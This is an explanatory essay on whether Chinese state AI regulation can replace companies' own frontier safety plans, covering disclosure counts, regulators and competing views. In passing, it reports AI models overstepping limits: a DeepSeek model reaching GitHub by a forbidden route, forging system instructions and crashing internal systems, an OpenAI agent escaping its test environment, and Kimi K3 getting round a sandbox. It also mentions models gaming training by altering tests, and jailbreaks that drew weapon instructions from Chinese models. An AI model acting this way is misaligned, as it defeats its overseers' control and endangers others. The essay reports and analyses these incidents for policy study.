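# Whether state regulation in China can stand in for AI companies' own safety policies

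## What Chinese AI developers publish about safety, and who regulates them

The Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba (which makes the Qwen models), Moonshot (Kimi) and Zhipu (GLM), which goes by Z.ai abroad, build frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time. Many of these models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the trained parameters, run the model and modify it.

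The leading American developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, publish safety reports with some of their major launches, and each has a standing policy on what it will do as its models become more dangerous. Chinese developers publish far fewer safety reports and policies. One political explanation is that safety policy in China belongs to regulators and the Communist Party, so a company that wrote its own plan would be duplicating the state's work or telling the state how to do it. Judging this explanation requires knowing how little the companies publish and what powers Chinese officials have over AI safety.

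### The disclosure count

In October 2026 SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, published a count of safety disclosures for 857 models that nine Chinese developers had released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The nine were the four companies above plus ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, MiniMax and StepFun. According to the Reuters story in The Indian Express, 31 of the releases (3.6%) had a published safety result that a reader could match to a specific model, and nine (1.1%) had one at or before launch. The researchers found no safety disclosure for 813. Press reports of the count do not explain the other 13 releases, which fall in neither group.

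SemiAnalysis counted a safety result only if it was a figure or a substantive finding about one named model. The result could concern harmful or toxic output, privacy, the requests a model refuses, its resistance to jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards), or dangerous capabilities (abilities that could enable mass harm, such as serious help with biological weapons or cyberattacks). According to Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), the researchers collected 741 product models and 116 research models, recorded each one's release date, licence and whether its weights were open, and then searched model cards, launch notes and technical reports for results. General assurances did not count. DeepSeek, for instance, has a public document describing safety evaluations, adversarial testing and internal risk management, but it does not show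 how any particular DeepSeek model performed.

The figure of 31 overstates how much the companies have published about mass harm, because even a table of refusal rates would count as a disclosure. Antipov (2026) reports in *Дешевле, злее и без соплей* that only four of the nine publications available at launch described behavioural safety, and only three documents included tests of cyberattack or biological capabilities. Z.ai came closest to a proper assessment of these capabilities, with GLM-5.3. Results for another 16 models came out after release, with a median delay of 42 days and a maximum of 349. That is very late for an open-weight model, because nobody can recall the copies that people have already downloaded. SemiAnalysis also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public tests covering cyber risks, biological risks and loss of control, meaning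 that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system.

These percentages depend partly on how SemiAnalysis counted. It counted every variant separately and did not extend a flagship's result to smaller versions, so a developer that published full results for its best model and then released the same model in nine smaller sizes would score one disclosure in ten. Companies also name and divide their versions differently, so SemiAnalysis warned against turning the figures into a ranking. The count also starts in 2021, about two years before Anthropic published the first company safety plan, so some of the 857 date from a time when nobody expected such disclosures. But the early start doesn't explain all the missing results. Antipov reports that 93% of the reasoning models in the sample (models that work through a problem at length before answering) had no published results,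 and reasoning models are a recent development.

A bigger limitation is that the researchers counted only what companies published. As the Reuters reporter Eduardo Baptista notes, the count does not show whether the companies tested their models internally. Colville writes in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that many Chinese labs withhold the details of internal safety tests. This matters for the political explanation, because a developer that tests privately and gives the results to a regulator would look the same in the count as one that never tests.

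SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers, so its count alone can't show that Chinese companies are unusual. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) provides better evidence. The institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, had a panel of outside experts grade eight companies. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had no public safety framework at the time, according to Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test*, and all three received grades in the D range. The panel saw a substantial gap between the top three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and the other five.

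The lower group included xAI and Meta as well as the Chinese companies. The institute found major gaps across the group in risk assessment disclosures, safety frameworks and whistleblowing policies. Chinese regulation cannot explain thin disclosure at two American companies, so it may not fully explain it at the Chinese ones either. More ordinary causes are also possible, such as a smaller safety staff, a rush to release or a lack of customer demand for the documents. The same panel credited Chinese companies with being subject to binding national requirements to label AI-generated content and report incidents, which their American rivals were not. The reviewers thought these requirements gave the Chinese companies stronger baseline accountability in some respects.

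### What a company safety plan contains

A company safety plan is a developer's published policy saying which dangerous capabilities it tests for, what safeguards each level of capability requires and when it would hold a model back. Anthropic calls its plan a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. The plans differ a good deal and the companies can rewrite them. A plan that did everything one could reasonably ask of it would perform nine functions:

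- It sets risk thresholds. The developer says in advance what level of ability would change its obligations, for example the point at which a model could give an untrained person real help in making a pathogen.
- It commits the developer to dangerous-capability tests that show whether a model has reached a threshold. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) gives an idea of what companies publish here: scores on question sets about biological and chemical knowledge with weapons uses, results on a benchmark of cyber tasks, and sometimes a statement that the final tests used the same version of the model that went on sale.
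- It matches safeguards to the results, such as filters on biology questions or restricted access for a model with strong hacking skills.
- It states the conditions for holding back a model. Z.ai did something like this after the SemiAnalysis count closed, when it offered GLM 5.4 through its own service and, as the programmer Simon Willison noted, put off releasing the weights until it had completed "safety hardening". A plan would have told outsiders beforehand what hardening was necessary and who would judge it complete.
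- It provides for the security of model weights, so that thieves or foreign intelligence services cannot copy a model the developer has decided to restrict.
- It lays down rules for internal use. A model can do harm inside the company, while engineers are training it or using it to write code, months before any customer sees it.
- It covers incident reporting: who hears about it when something goes wrong, and how soon.
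- It brings in outside review by people whose pay and promotion do not depend on the launch.
- It requires publication of the policy and of the results, so that others can compare what the developer promised with what it did.

Even the American plans cover this list only in part. In November 2025 the institute recorded that Anthropic's policy had no formal threshold for cyber capabilities at any level, although Anthropic was testing for them and publishing results.

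A state could perform most of these functions itself. Officials can set thresholds, order tests, forbid a release or inspect a data centre, all without telling the public. Colville explains, for example, that under measures China adopted in 2025, companies must report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but have no duty to disclose them publicly. Publication is the hardest function for a state to take over quietly. A private report may help a regulator as much as a published one, but foreign governments, independent researchers and the people who download the weights cannot read it.

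Company plans deal with two kinds of danger, dangerous capabilities and misalignment, and a rule or test aimed at one can easily miss the other. A dangerous capability is something harmful that a model is able to do, such as writing working attack software for a criminal who asks for it. The model does what its user wanted, and the danger comes from its skill. Misalignment is when a model pursues ends or uses means that its developers and users did not intend, and even a fairly weak model can be misaligned. Colville relates that DeepSeek has reported that one of its own models reached the code-hosting site GitHub although its other routes there were closed, tried to forge official system instructions, and brought down internal systems. No outsider was harmed, but clearly nobody had asked the model to do any of this.

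Evaluators test for a dangerous capability by asking the model to carry out the harmful task, preferably with its safeguards off, and scoring how far it gets. They test for misalignment by setting an ordinary task that leaves some opportunity to cheat and watching whether the model takes it. Loss of control becomes a serious possibility when a model is both capable of evading its overseers and inclined to do so. Evaluators learn very little about either the capability or the inclination by checking whether a chatbot gives forbidden answers about politics.

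### The regulators

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the lead regulator of AI services for the public. Before launching a generative AI service for the public, a provider must submit the service and a security assessment of it to the CAC, which can delay the launch. This procedure is known as filing. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, says in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* that these approvals were essentially licences in 2023, when companies held up releases for three to six months, but have since become more like registration.

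The state registry lists services, whereas SemiAnalysis counted models. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape* points out that the many models of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot appear in the registry as just three entries: DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi. An outsider therefore can't use the registry to work out which of the 857 releases an official has examined.

Other government bodies are also involved in AI. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) licenses telecommunications and internet businesses and directs industrial policy for software and hardware. Its research academy, CAICT, tests models. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes a round in which companies could register their models for assessment in June and July, and CAICT would then issue certificates and publicise the results. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, investigates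 cybercrime and can inspect and penalise companies over the security of their networks. The Ministry of State Security, the civilian intelligence service, investigates espionage and other threats to national security and can require companies to cooperate.

The Ministry of Science and Technology funds research and helps set the rules for its ethical review, and it may now also help control who gets frontier models. On 16 October 2026, it joined the Ministry of Commerce in proposing export controls on AI. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that companies had to start registering the listed exports immediately, while the controls were opened for a month of comments. The draft uses capability and scale as triggers, which is unusual in Chinese AI rules. According to Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, exporters would need a licence for a frontier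 model that has at least two trillion parameters, used at least 10^26 computing operations in training, or ranks in the top ten of a leaderboard. They could not export systems with strong abilities to write malicious code, escape from sandboxes (sealed test environments) or copy themselves. Because the controls apply only to exports, a developer could comply without running any safety tests to protect users in China, even if the ministries adopt the draft in full.

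TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, writes AI safety standards and frameworks under the CAC's guidance but has no power to punish anyone. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) calls it China's most influential AI standards body.

The Party leadership ranks above all of these bodies and can set priorities for every ministry and overrule any of them. Its link to the CAC is the closest, since the CAC is also the office of a Party commission on cyberspace that Xi Jinping chairs. This is part of why the political explanation seems plausible at first. A company that publishes its own view of catastrophic risk is commenting on a subject on which the leadership may already have a position, or may soon adopt one.

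These bodies issue both binding rules and guidance. Binding rules, such as the filing requirement, carry legal duties and penalties. Guidance, which includes frameworks and recommended standards, carries neither by itself, although companies may follow it and regulators may later write it into law. On 14 September 2026 TC260 published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, warning of models that take permissions or resources without authorisation, deceive their evaluators and conceal their capabilities. Because the framework is guidance, it does not by itself show that China regulates misalignment. SemiAnalysis reads the binding rules as mainly governing applications and their effects on users.

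### Two questions

The political explanation combines two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that regulation is the reason the companies are silent, and the second is that regulation covers the risks that a company plan would cover.

A developer might say nothing about biological weapons because it considers the subject the government's responsibility, even though the government's tests don't cover biology. Regulation would then explain the silence without reducing the risk. Alternatively, the security ministries might test every frontier model thoroughly and in secret, while the companies kept quiet for unrelated commercial reasons. The public record would look much the same in both cases, so the number of disclosures cannot show whether state regulation can stand in for companies' own safety policies.

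Under the substitution view, state oversight takes the place of company safety plans, which is why companies publish none. Under the gap view, state oversight is real but aimed at other risks, and it leaves dangerous capabilities and misalignment largely to the companies. Under the complement view, state guidance and company practice are developing together and depend on each other, so a framework like TC260's would achieve little until developers turned it into their own tests and decisions.

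## The case that state oversight makes company safety plans redundant or presumptuous

State oversight could lead a Chinese company not to publish a safety plan for two reasons, and a company might act on one without considering the other. The redundancy claim is that if the law already obliges every developer to test its models and report accidents, a plan that promises the same adds nothing. The presumption claim is that a plan would cause offence, because the state decides what counts as a danger to national security and a private company that announces its own red lines pre-empts that decision.

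### The redundancy claim

A company that writes its own safety plan can also rewrite it, and Anthropic gives supporters of the redundancy claim a strong example. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause the scaling of its models or delay their release whenever it could not meet the safety requirements it had set for their level of capability. Version 3.0, which Anthropic issued in February 2026 without needing a regulator's permission, dropped that promise. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic now commits to delaying a model only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead over its competitors.

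Other companies have retreated too. Google DeepMind wrote in its first framework that it would pause development or deployment in some circumstances, and in its second that it might. Its third has no such commitment. OpenAI reserved the right in April 2025 to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Meta had an instruction to stop when a model reached the highest risk level, but replaced it with one to continue with mitigations. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the institute's findings suggest that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have put a durable alternative in place. A supporter of the redundancy claim would reply that the Chinese government has already put one in place.

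Anthropic's reasons for the change support this argument more than the change itself does. Anthropic argued that the level of catastrophic risk depends on what several developers do, so strict measures by one company alone could be counterproductive. If that's right, a single company's pledge was never worth very much, and the world needs somebody who can make all the competitors stop together. A government can do this within its own borders. A binding rule applies to both DeepSeek and Alibaba, so neither falls behind the other by obeying it.

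A regulator is also independent of the company, so the CAC can hold up a launch whether or not the company agrees. By contrast, OpenAI's leadership can override its internal Safety Advisory Group, and the Future of Life Institute could not establish which body inside Google DeepMind, if any, could halt a deployment against its executives' wishes. A company would also need staff to draft a public safety policy. Z.ai told the institute that its safety centre has ten or more technical employees, who work on immediate product safety such as preventing jailbreaks. Taking some of them off that work would make little sense if the law already covered the same issues.

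Although a company can't revoke a binding rule, the government can relax it, as Chinese officials have done with filing since 2023. Anthropic's retreat at least happened in public. Anyone can compare the 2023 and 2026 texts, and the institute's reviewers criticised the company for the difference. If an official quietly stops asking for a test, outsiders may never find out. Anthropic also kept much of its plan. The April 2026 version still requires an outside review when a report on a highly capable model has significant redactions. The episode is good evidence that a company may abandon a promise to pause, but weaker evidence that the rest of a plan is worthless.

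Regulation also doesn't always replace company plans. SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, requires developers to review their safety frameworks at least once a year and to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. Regulation seems to have encouraged these companies to write plans. Chinese rules would make such plans redundant only if officials had taken on the work themselves, or had ordered companies to do it and report privately.

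### Who makes the redundancy claim

The clearest statement of this case comes from the Future of Life Institute's summer 2025 AI Safety Index, which gave Z.ai and DeepSeek failing grades. The institute cautioned that it had scored companies on self-governance and information-sharing, which it considered far less prominent in Chinese corporate culture. It added that because China already had regulations for advanced AI, there was "less reliance on AI safety self-governance" there than in the United States and Britain, which had passed no such regulation on frontier AI. In its list of limitations, the institute also said that Chinese companies had less incentive to regulate themselves.

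The institute offered this caveat as a warning about how to read the grades, not as a finding about why the companies kept quiet, and it cited no company as giving that explanation. The caveat also combined regulation with a corporate culture of reticence, which could keep companies silent even if China had no AI rules. The institute plainly did not think that regulation made plans unnecessary. In the same edition, it urged DeepSeek to publish a safety framework and Z.ai to publish the one it had promised at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul.

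By July 2026 the Future of Life Institute had turned the caveat into a criticism. It told Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek to move beyond "passive deference to regulation", and warned that leaving everything to government guidance was "complete passivity" as a strategy for highly advanced AI. It attributed their ratings largely to the Chinese regulatory environment and gave the companies little credit for safety leadership of their own.

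Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, written by a participant in unofficial talks between American and Chinese specialists, reports that in May 2026 many Chinese experts felt their country had built a fairly comprehensive governance structure, involving several agencies and every layer of the industry. They felt the United States lacked even a basic federal framework, and some asked why Americans should be leading the conversation on AI safety at all. The Americans usually replied that SB 53 and existing laws on consumer protection and cybersecurity already apply to AI.

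These unnamed experts were comparing governments. They did not say that a Chinese company needs no safety plan, although one could easily extend their view to that conclusion. There is also reason to be careful about the word "comprehensive", because a country can have thorough rules on content and copyright but very few on loss of control. In the same account, the Chinese participants were mostly concerned with chip restrictions, model filing, content compliance, human-like chatbots and copyright, whereas the Americans wanted to discuss catastrophic risks and loss of control.

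In a simpler version of the argument, Mint, an Indian business newspaper, says a fundamental difference between the two countries is that a number of Chinese safeguards come from the government and do not depend on companies' voluntary commitments. That difference in origin leaves open whether the safeguards are the right ones. Mint also lists measures that DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent have introduced themselves, so it doesn't portray the companies as leaving everything to officials.

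### The crackdown and the loosening

The claim that company safety plans are presumptuous depends much more on recent Chinese politics. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes a cycle in which the leadership tightens control over technology companies when the economy and Chinese technology both look strong, and loosens it when they look weak.

The state tightened its control over companies between 2020 and late 2022. Regulators suspended the stock-market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, at the last minute, shortly after Alibaba's co-founder Jack Ma publicly criticised China's financial regulation. They fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices and opened a cybersecurity investigation into the ride-hailing company Didi immediately after it listed its shares in the United States. State entities acquired board seats at some technology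 companies. Officials also wrecked the for-profit tutoring industry, which had been worth tens of billions of dollars, and this suggested to other companies that being large would not protect them.

Then OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Chinese AI suddenly looked backward in a year when economic growth had fallen to 3.1%. The CAC's first draft of its generative AI rules, in April 2023, took the same approach as the crackdown. Its requirements included making developers ensure that all their training data and outputs were true and accurate, which no developer could do. Chinese scholars held roundtables and published articles proposing changes, while Baidu and other large companies "quietly lobbied" for similar ones, according to Singer and Sheehan. The CAC adopted many of the suggestions in the final version that July.

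DeepSeek's success in early 2025 restored the leadership's confidence in Chinese AI, but the economy was still weak, so the usual cycle was not a clear guide to what would come next. The success also brought DeepSeek uncomfortable attention. Provincial officials reportedly began screening investors before they could meet the company's leaders, and some employees reportedly handed in their passports because they had access to information that might count as a state secret.

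### The presumption claim

Singer and Sheehan come closest to stating the claim that company safety plans would be presumptuous. They write that many Chinese AI companies used to have fairly wide latitude to set their own policies, including on frontier safety, but "may now be more hesitant" to depart on their own from the Party's implicit norms. This is two outside analysts' conjecture about companies' caution in general, and they do not use it to explain the absence of safety plans. The fuller argument has to be inferred from the political background.

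The argument would be that a company that publishes red lines is telling the public that a Chinese model may soon be able to help someone build a weapon, and implying that the existing rules don't deal with the problem. The company is also reserving the right to decide for itself when to stop work on a technology that the leadership wants hospitals, factories and local governments to adopt as part of a national campaign called AI+. Publishing test results might be riskier still. If what a DeepSeek engineer knows can be a state secret, perhaps a detailed account of how well a DeepSeek model writes attack software can be one too. Because the norms are implicit, the company can't look up what it may say, and its executives remember what happened to Ant. If it says nothing, the penalty is a bad grade from a foreign non-profit.

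This is plausible, but the crackdown supports it only loosely. Regulators pursued Ant, Alibaba and Didi over finance, competition and data, not for being too outspoken about safety. Jack Ma had attacked the regulators, whereas a developer that promised to test whether its models could help someone make biological weapons would presumably be supporting their aims. Of the four companies, only Alibaba was a major target, and DeepSeek and Moonshot did not exist until 2023. Soon after the crackdown, companies also pressed the CAC to change the generative AI rules, and they got many of the changes they wanted. They avoided doing this in public, which fits a milder version of the claim, that a company may disagree with officials so long as it does so privately.

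The dates are a bigger problem. If Chinese companies had wide latitude on frontier safety until early 2025, fear of departing from Party norms can't easily explain why they published no plans in 2023 and 2024, when the leading Western developers were publishing their first. They must have had some other reason then, perhaps that their models were further behind the frontier, and that reason may still apply.

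National security is not a sufficient explanation either. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered Anthropic's Fable 5 suspended within days of its release, according to the Future of Life Institute. American officials evidently see frontier models as their business too, yet American companies still publish red lines. The claim that company safety plans are presumptuous therefore has to rest on something more particular to China, such as unpredictable penalties or the Party's dislike of independent voices on policy.

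### What the companies say

Neither the institute's caveat nor Singer and Sheehan's paper quotes a company saying that it hasn't published a plan because doing so would be redundant or presumptuous. Z.ai, the only Chinese company to complete the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey, came closest to a direct answer. The institute asked whether it had a plan for keeping artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work, controllable and safe. Z.ai replied that it had an internal plan. It gave the field's rapid development and the many remaining uncertainties about solutions as its reasons for not publishing the plan, and did not mention regulation.

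Z.ai's answer is slight evidence against the claim that state oversight makes company safety plans redundant. The company could easily have written that the government already regulates this, which would have flattered officials and given foreign critics a decent reply, but it wrote something else. The answer is much weaker evidence on whether such plans are presumptuous, since a company afraid of seeming to pre-empt the Party would be unlikely to say so on a form that an American non-profit was going to publish.

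Some of Z.ai's other answers do suggest that it deals with officials more than with the public. It reported having a 24-hour protocol for communicating with government agencies about particular kinds of risk. It also appears to have a written policy of notifying a regulator, but not the public, if testing shows that a model exceeds its threshold for unacceptable risk. The institute could not verify any of this. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud did not return the survey and the Index does not cover Moonshot, so the only company testimony comes from Z.ai, which gave a different reason.

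### What each claim predicts

If the redundancy claim is true, Chinese law should contain a binding duty or an official power for nearly all nine functions of a company plan. The state would have to define dangerous capabilities, order tests for them and decide what happens to a model that has them. A general instruction to develop AI safely would not be enough. The rules would also need to apply before launch, because a duty that begins when a service opens to the public leaves weight security and internal use of the model entirely to the developer. Publication is the only function that a supporter of the claim could reasonably concede the law doesn't cover.

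State guidance would not make company safety plans redundant, however good its contents, because a developer can disregard it as freely as Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Guidance therefore lacks the advantage that binding state duties have over voluntary ones. Early signs on this point do not favor the redundancy argument. In the summary of Chinese regulation that the Future of Life Institute gave its 2026 reviewers, the entry on existential safety consisted of leaders' speeches and a guidance framework, with no binding instrument.

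The presumption claim is mainly that companies should not discuss a danger until officials have named it, and should then use the officials' words. Shared wording alone is poor evidence that companies follow this order. In December 2024 CAICT announced a set of safety commitments by Chinese companies, and Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted how strongly they resembled the ones that mostly foreign companies had made in Seoul that May. A company that repeats CAICT's phrases is therefore also repeating international ones. The dates of company statements are more informative, as are any expressions in them that otherwise only Chinese officials use. Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments months before CAICT's announcement, which is hard to reconcile with a strict version of the claim.

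The best way to tell the two claims apart is to look at what companies do after officials act. If the CAC issued a binding rule on biological risks, the redundancy claim implies that developers would have less reason to publish their own policies on them. The presumption claim implies that they would be freer to publish, because officials had made the subject safe to discuss. Where the state has no rule on a danger, redundancy doesn't excuse a company's silence, but presumption makes that danger the riskiest subject for a company to raise. A supporter therefore can't argue both that the law already takes care of biological risks at DeepSeek and that DeepSeek is waiting for officials to bring them up.

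## The views that state oversight leaves a gap or works alongside company policy

No one in this debate disputes that Chinese AI companies are heavily regulated. People who think state oversight leaves a gap object that most of the regulation concerns political content. Those who think it works alongside company policy believe that Chinese officials and companies are gradually beginning to address the same dangers as Western plans.

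### What triggers a duty

SemiAnalysis makes a legal case that state oversight leaves a gap. As The Indian Express reports the argument, China's binding rules mainly govern applications and their effects on users, and don't require frontier developers to assess a model's risks based on its capabilities or to publish such an assessment. SemiAnalysis adds that TC260's latest framework doesn't impose mandatory duties based on capabilities either.

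Suppose a developer offers two models through the same public chatbot, and the second is far better at breaking into other people's computers. On this reading, the developer has the same duties for both under state rules. Under a company safety plan, the second model might cross a threshold that requires further tests, tighter security and perhaps a delay.

Matt Sheehan's description of the filing process supports SemiAnalysis's view. He told ChinaTalk that companies must run a battery of tests and submit the results, that the overwhelming majority of this effort goes to political and social content, and that the required tests do not cover cyberattacks. In an earlier ChinaTalk conversation, *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, he suggested that compliance work helps create the gap, because Chinese labs have so many obligations that they don't add voluntary tests for frontier risks, while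 American labs, which have little regulation to comply with, put a lot of energy into such tests.

If Sheehan is right, regulation explains some of the companies' silence, as the substitution view holds, but leaves the danger unchanged. But he gave no evidence that the compliance staff would otherwise be testing for biological weapons. Meta and xAI have also disclosed little, even though they are lightly regulated.

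Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* reports that researchers at the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, used a simple jailbreak to get instructions for making anthrax and explosives from DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen-3-Max. OpenAI had closed the same loophole long before, and it terminated the researchers' accounts after they tried one of the prompts. The results show that close regulation had not made the two Chinese models refuse these requests, though a few prompts can't establish whether the instructions would bring anyone closer to a working weapon.

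The legal argument is weakened by its reliance on the text of the rules, because Chinese officials also act beyond that text. Sheehan doubts that a Chinese lab would simply release a model with the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos, even though the lab could satisfy the letter of the filing rules. He also mentions that a recent CAC campaign on AI applications forced MiniMax to add safeguards against generating malicious code. The draft export controls would apply based on a model's capability, but only to models going abroad. So SemiAnalysis seems right about the domestic rules, but a regulator with this much informal power might still step in if a model alarmed officials.

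### What only the developer can see

A second argument for the gap view is that officials examine a service when a company is about to offer it to the public, but misalignment arises earlier, in training and in the company's own use of the model. This argument would hold even if the CAC added every test a Western lab runs.

According to Sheehan, the CAC has historically received a developer's test results, along with accounts and API access (a connection for sending requests to the model), but not the weights. An official can use this access to ask a chatbot thousands of questions, but the answers may reveal very little about how the model behaved in training. Developers train models partly by setting them tasks and rewarding success, and a model may learn to earn the reward by cheating, for instance by altering the test that its code is supposed to pass. The evidence of this is in the training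 logs. The developer may then give the model access to internal code and servers that customers never use. By the time of filing, the developer may also have trained away the visible cheating, and an official with an account could not tell whether the tendency was gone or only its outward signs.

Outsiders might never have learned that DeepSeek's model reached GitHub by a forbidden route if the company had not disclosed it. The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) notes that a recent DeepSeek paper, co-written by the company's founder Liang Wenfeng, calls the behaviour of agents, AI systems that carry out tasks of many steps with little human help, "untrustworthy". An inspection tied to a public launch also does not cover evaluations inside a company. The most serious American case began in such an evaluation in July 2026, when an OpenAI agent broke out of the test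 environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

Outsiders can also observe misalignment, but generally only once they have the model or have become its victims. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that Hugging Face itself analysed the intrusion, with the help of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, and that Moonshot's Kimi K3 got round a sandbox belonging to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The developer has a chance to catch such behaviour sooner.

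The argument is also weaker for dangerous capabilities, which outsiders can measure at launch if they have enough access. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports Z.ai's results on ExploitBench, a test of whether models can develop attacks on real software flaws. Among the models Z.ai tested, only Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did better than its own GLM-5.3. The CAC could require any developer to run that test, or run it itself, without seeing any training logs.

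### The complement view

Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment set out much of the complement view in January 2025, after DeepSeek, Alibaba and 15 other Chinese companies had signed the safety commitments that CAICT announced. In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, Singer (2025) argued that a Chinese version of the Seoul commitments was useful because ideas about governance last longer in China if people can trace them to Chinese roots. The government therefore often launches a domestic project in the Party's vocabulary before joining an international one. For example, it announced its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration, an international statement on AI risks, in November 2023.

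Singer thinks the state and AI companies influence each other. The industry ministry oversees CAICT and guides the industry alliance that organised the commitments, so the companies' promises have some official weight. Recommendations and an industry pledge that the alliance's working groups produced in 2019 and 2020 also became the foundation for binding regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Singer hoped that companies in both countries could put up "temporary scaffolding" until governments built something permanent. If officials regularly build on companies' promises, a company plan is neither redundant nor presumptuous.

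Concordia AI, an AI safety and governance research group based in Beijing and Singapore, makes a similar case. Its founder, Brian Tse, told reporters that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ in how they frame and prioritise them. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* describes a new TC260 working group on AI safety, whose vice-chairs come from CAICT and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. The group's chair, Zhou Bowen, directs the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab. At its first meeting, on 31 March 2026, he called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". A few days later, TC260 listed agent safety among its priorities for the year.

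Zhou's laboratory, Shanghai AI Lab, has also worked with Concordia AI to write the nearest Chinese equivalent of a company safety plan. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) describes it as a detailed process for monitoring and managing the risks of frontier systems. This is probably the best evidence for the view that state oversight works alongside company policy, because Zhou, who is in charge of drafting state standards, already runs an organisation that has tried to write such a plan. But Shanghai AI Lab is a research institute and doesn't face the commercial pressures of Alibaba or Moonshot. Concordia AI is also trying to bring about the process it is reporting on.

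Parties can also agree about risks but disagree about what to do. Singer points out that the Seoul commitments centre on red lines and the steps a company will take if a model crosses one, whereas the Chinese commitments give more attention to data security and open-source models. He suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive when the government wanted to show that it was embracing AI. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by an American organisation that evaluates models, lists both capability thresholds and conditions for halting deployment among the features that company policies share. Leaving these out is a large omission, because a developer can then keep all its commitments and still release any model it likes.

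Elmgren and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them. Not all experts close to the government treat these dangers as urgent. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of AI but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it thought this was unlikely in the near term.

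### Emergency measures triggered by capability

In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025) propose that the government make company safety plans compulsory. They note that Chinese authorities now treat AI incidents as a possible source of catastrophe, comparable to natural disasters and epidemics. China's emergency framework has four phases, and company safety plans fit into the two that come before any disaster, prevention and monitoring.

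The developer would test its models throughout research and development, and a model that crossed one of the plan's preset thresholds would trigger the emergency measures. The paper recommends that regulators require evaluations of catastrophic risk and oblige frontier developers to maintain such plans.

Zhang and colleagues see a gap in state oversight and propose filling it with company policies that the state requires. They find that existing regulations require assessments before deployment and reports of incidents, but that measures to reduce catastrophic risk during development remain underdeveloped. Under their proposal, the government would order companies to write red lines. This would also address companies' fear of seeming presumptuous, since a company would be unlikely to offend the government by following its order.

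Regulators who can make companies test models for a long list of content risks could presumably also make them test for help with biological weapons, but they would need different expertise. Censors already know which political statements the Party forbids. Somebody would still have to work out how much help with a pathogen is too much, and few people are qualified to do that.

### Can officials get the information privately?

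A defender of the substitution view could answer the argument about training and internal use by saying that officials can order a developer to hand over logs, incident records and internal test results without making them public. Z.ai's reported 24-hour protocol with government agencies suggests that officials do receive some information this way.

However, officials would have to know what to ask for, and nothing in Sheehan's account of filing suggests that the CAC asks what happened during training. A regulator that did ask would still depend on the company having looked, because cheating is not obvious in the logs of a large training run. Staff have to decide to search for it, decide what counts as finding it, and record the result. A company that does all this and reports to the CAC already has a good part of a safety plan, which it keeps private. The reply therefore works best where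 the state and the company each do part of the job, as the complement view holds.

### Does guidance become law?

The defender also replies that guidance in China often precedes binding law, so critics who dismiss TC260's frameworks as voluntary are judging them too early. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards and regulatory tools much faster than the United States would. Ten days after TC260 released version 2.0 of its framework in September 2025, it invited organisations to help draft a standard for grading AI risks. *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, lists five grades based on where and how widely people use a system and how intelligent it is. The last factor could become the capability trigger that SemiAnalysis found missing.

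Generative AI is a completed case for testing this. The CAC's rules took effect in August 2023 and required providers to assess the security of their services, but gave little detail on how. TC260 published a draft of its basic security requirements that October and the final version in February 2024. Although this was formally only a technical document, companies had to assess their services against it to file, so what began as a draft became a condition of launching a chatbot within a few months. The requirements became a national standard in 2025.

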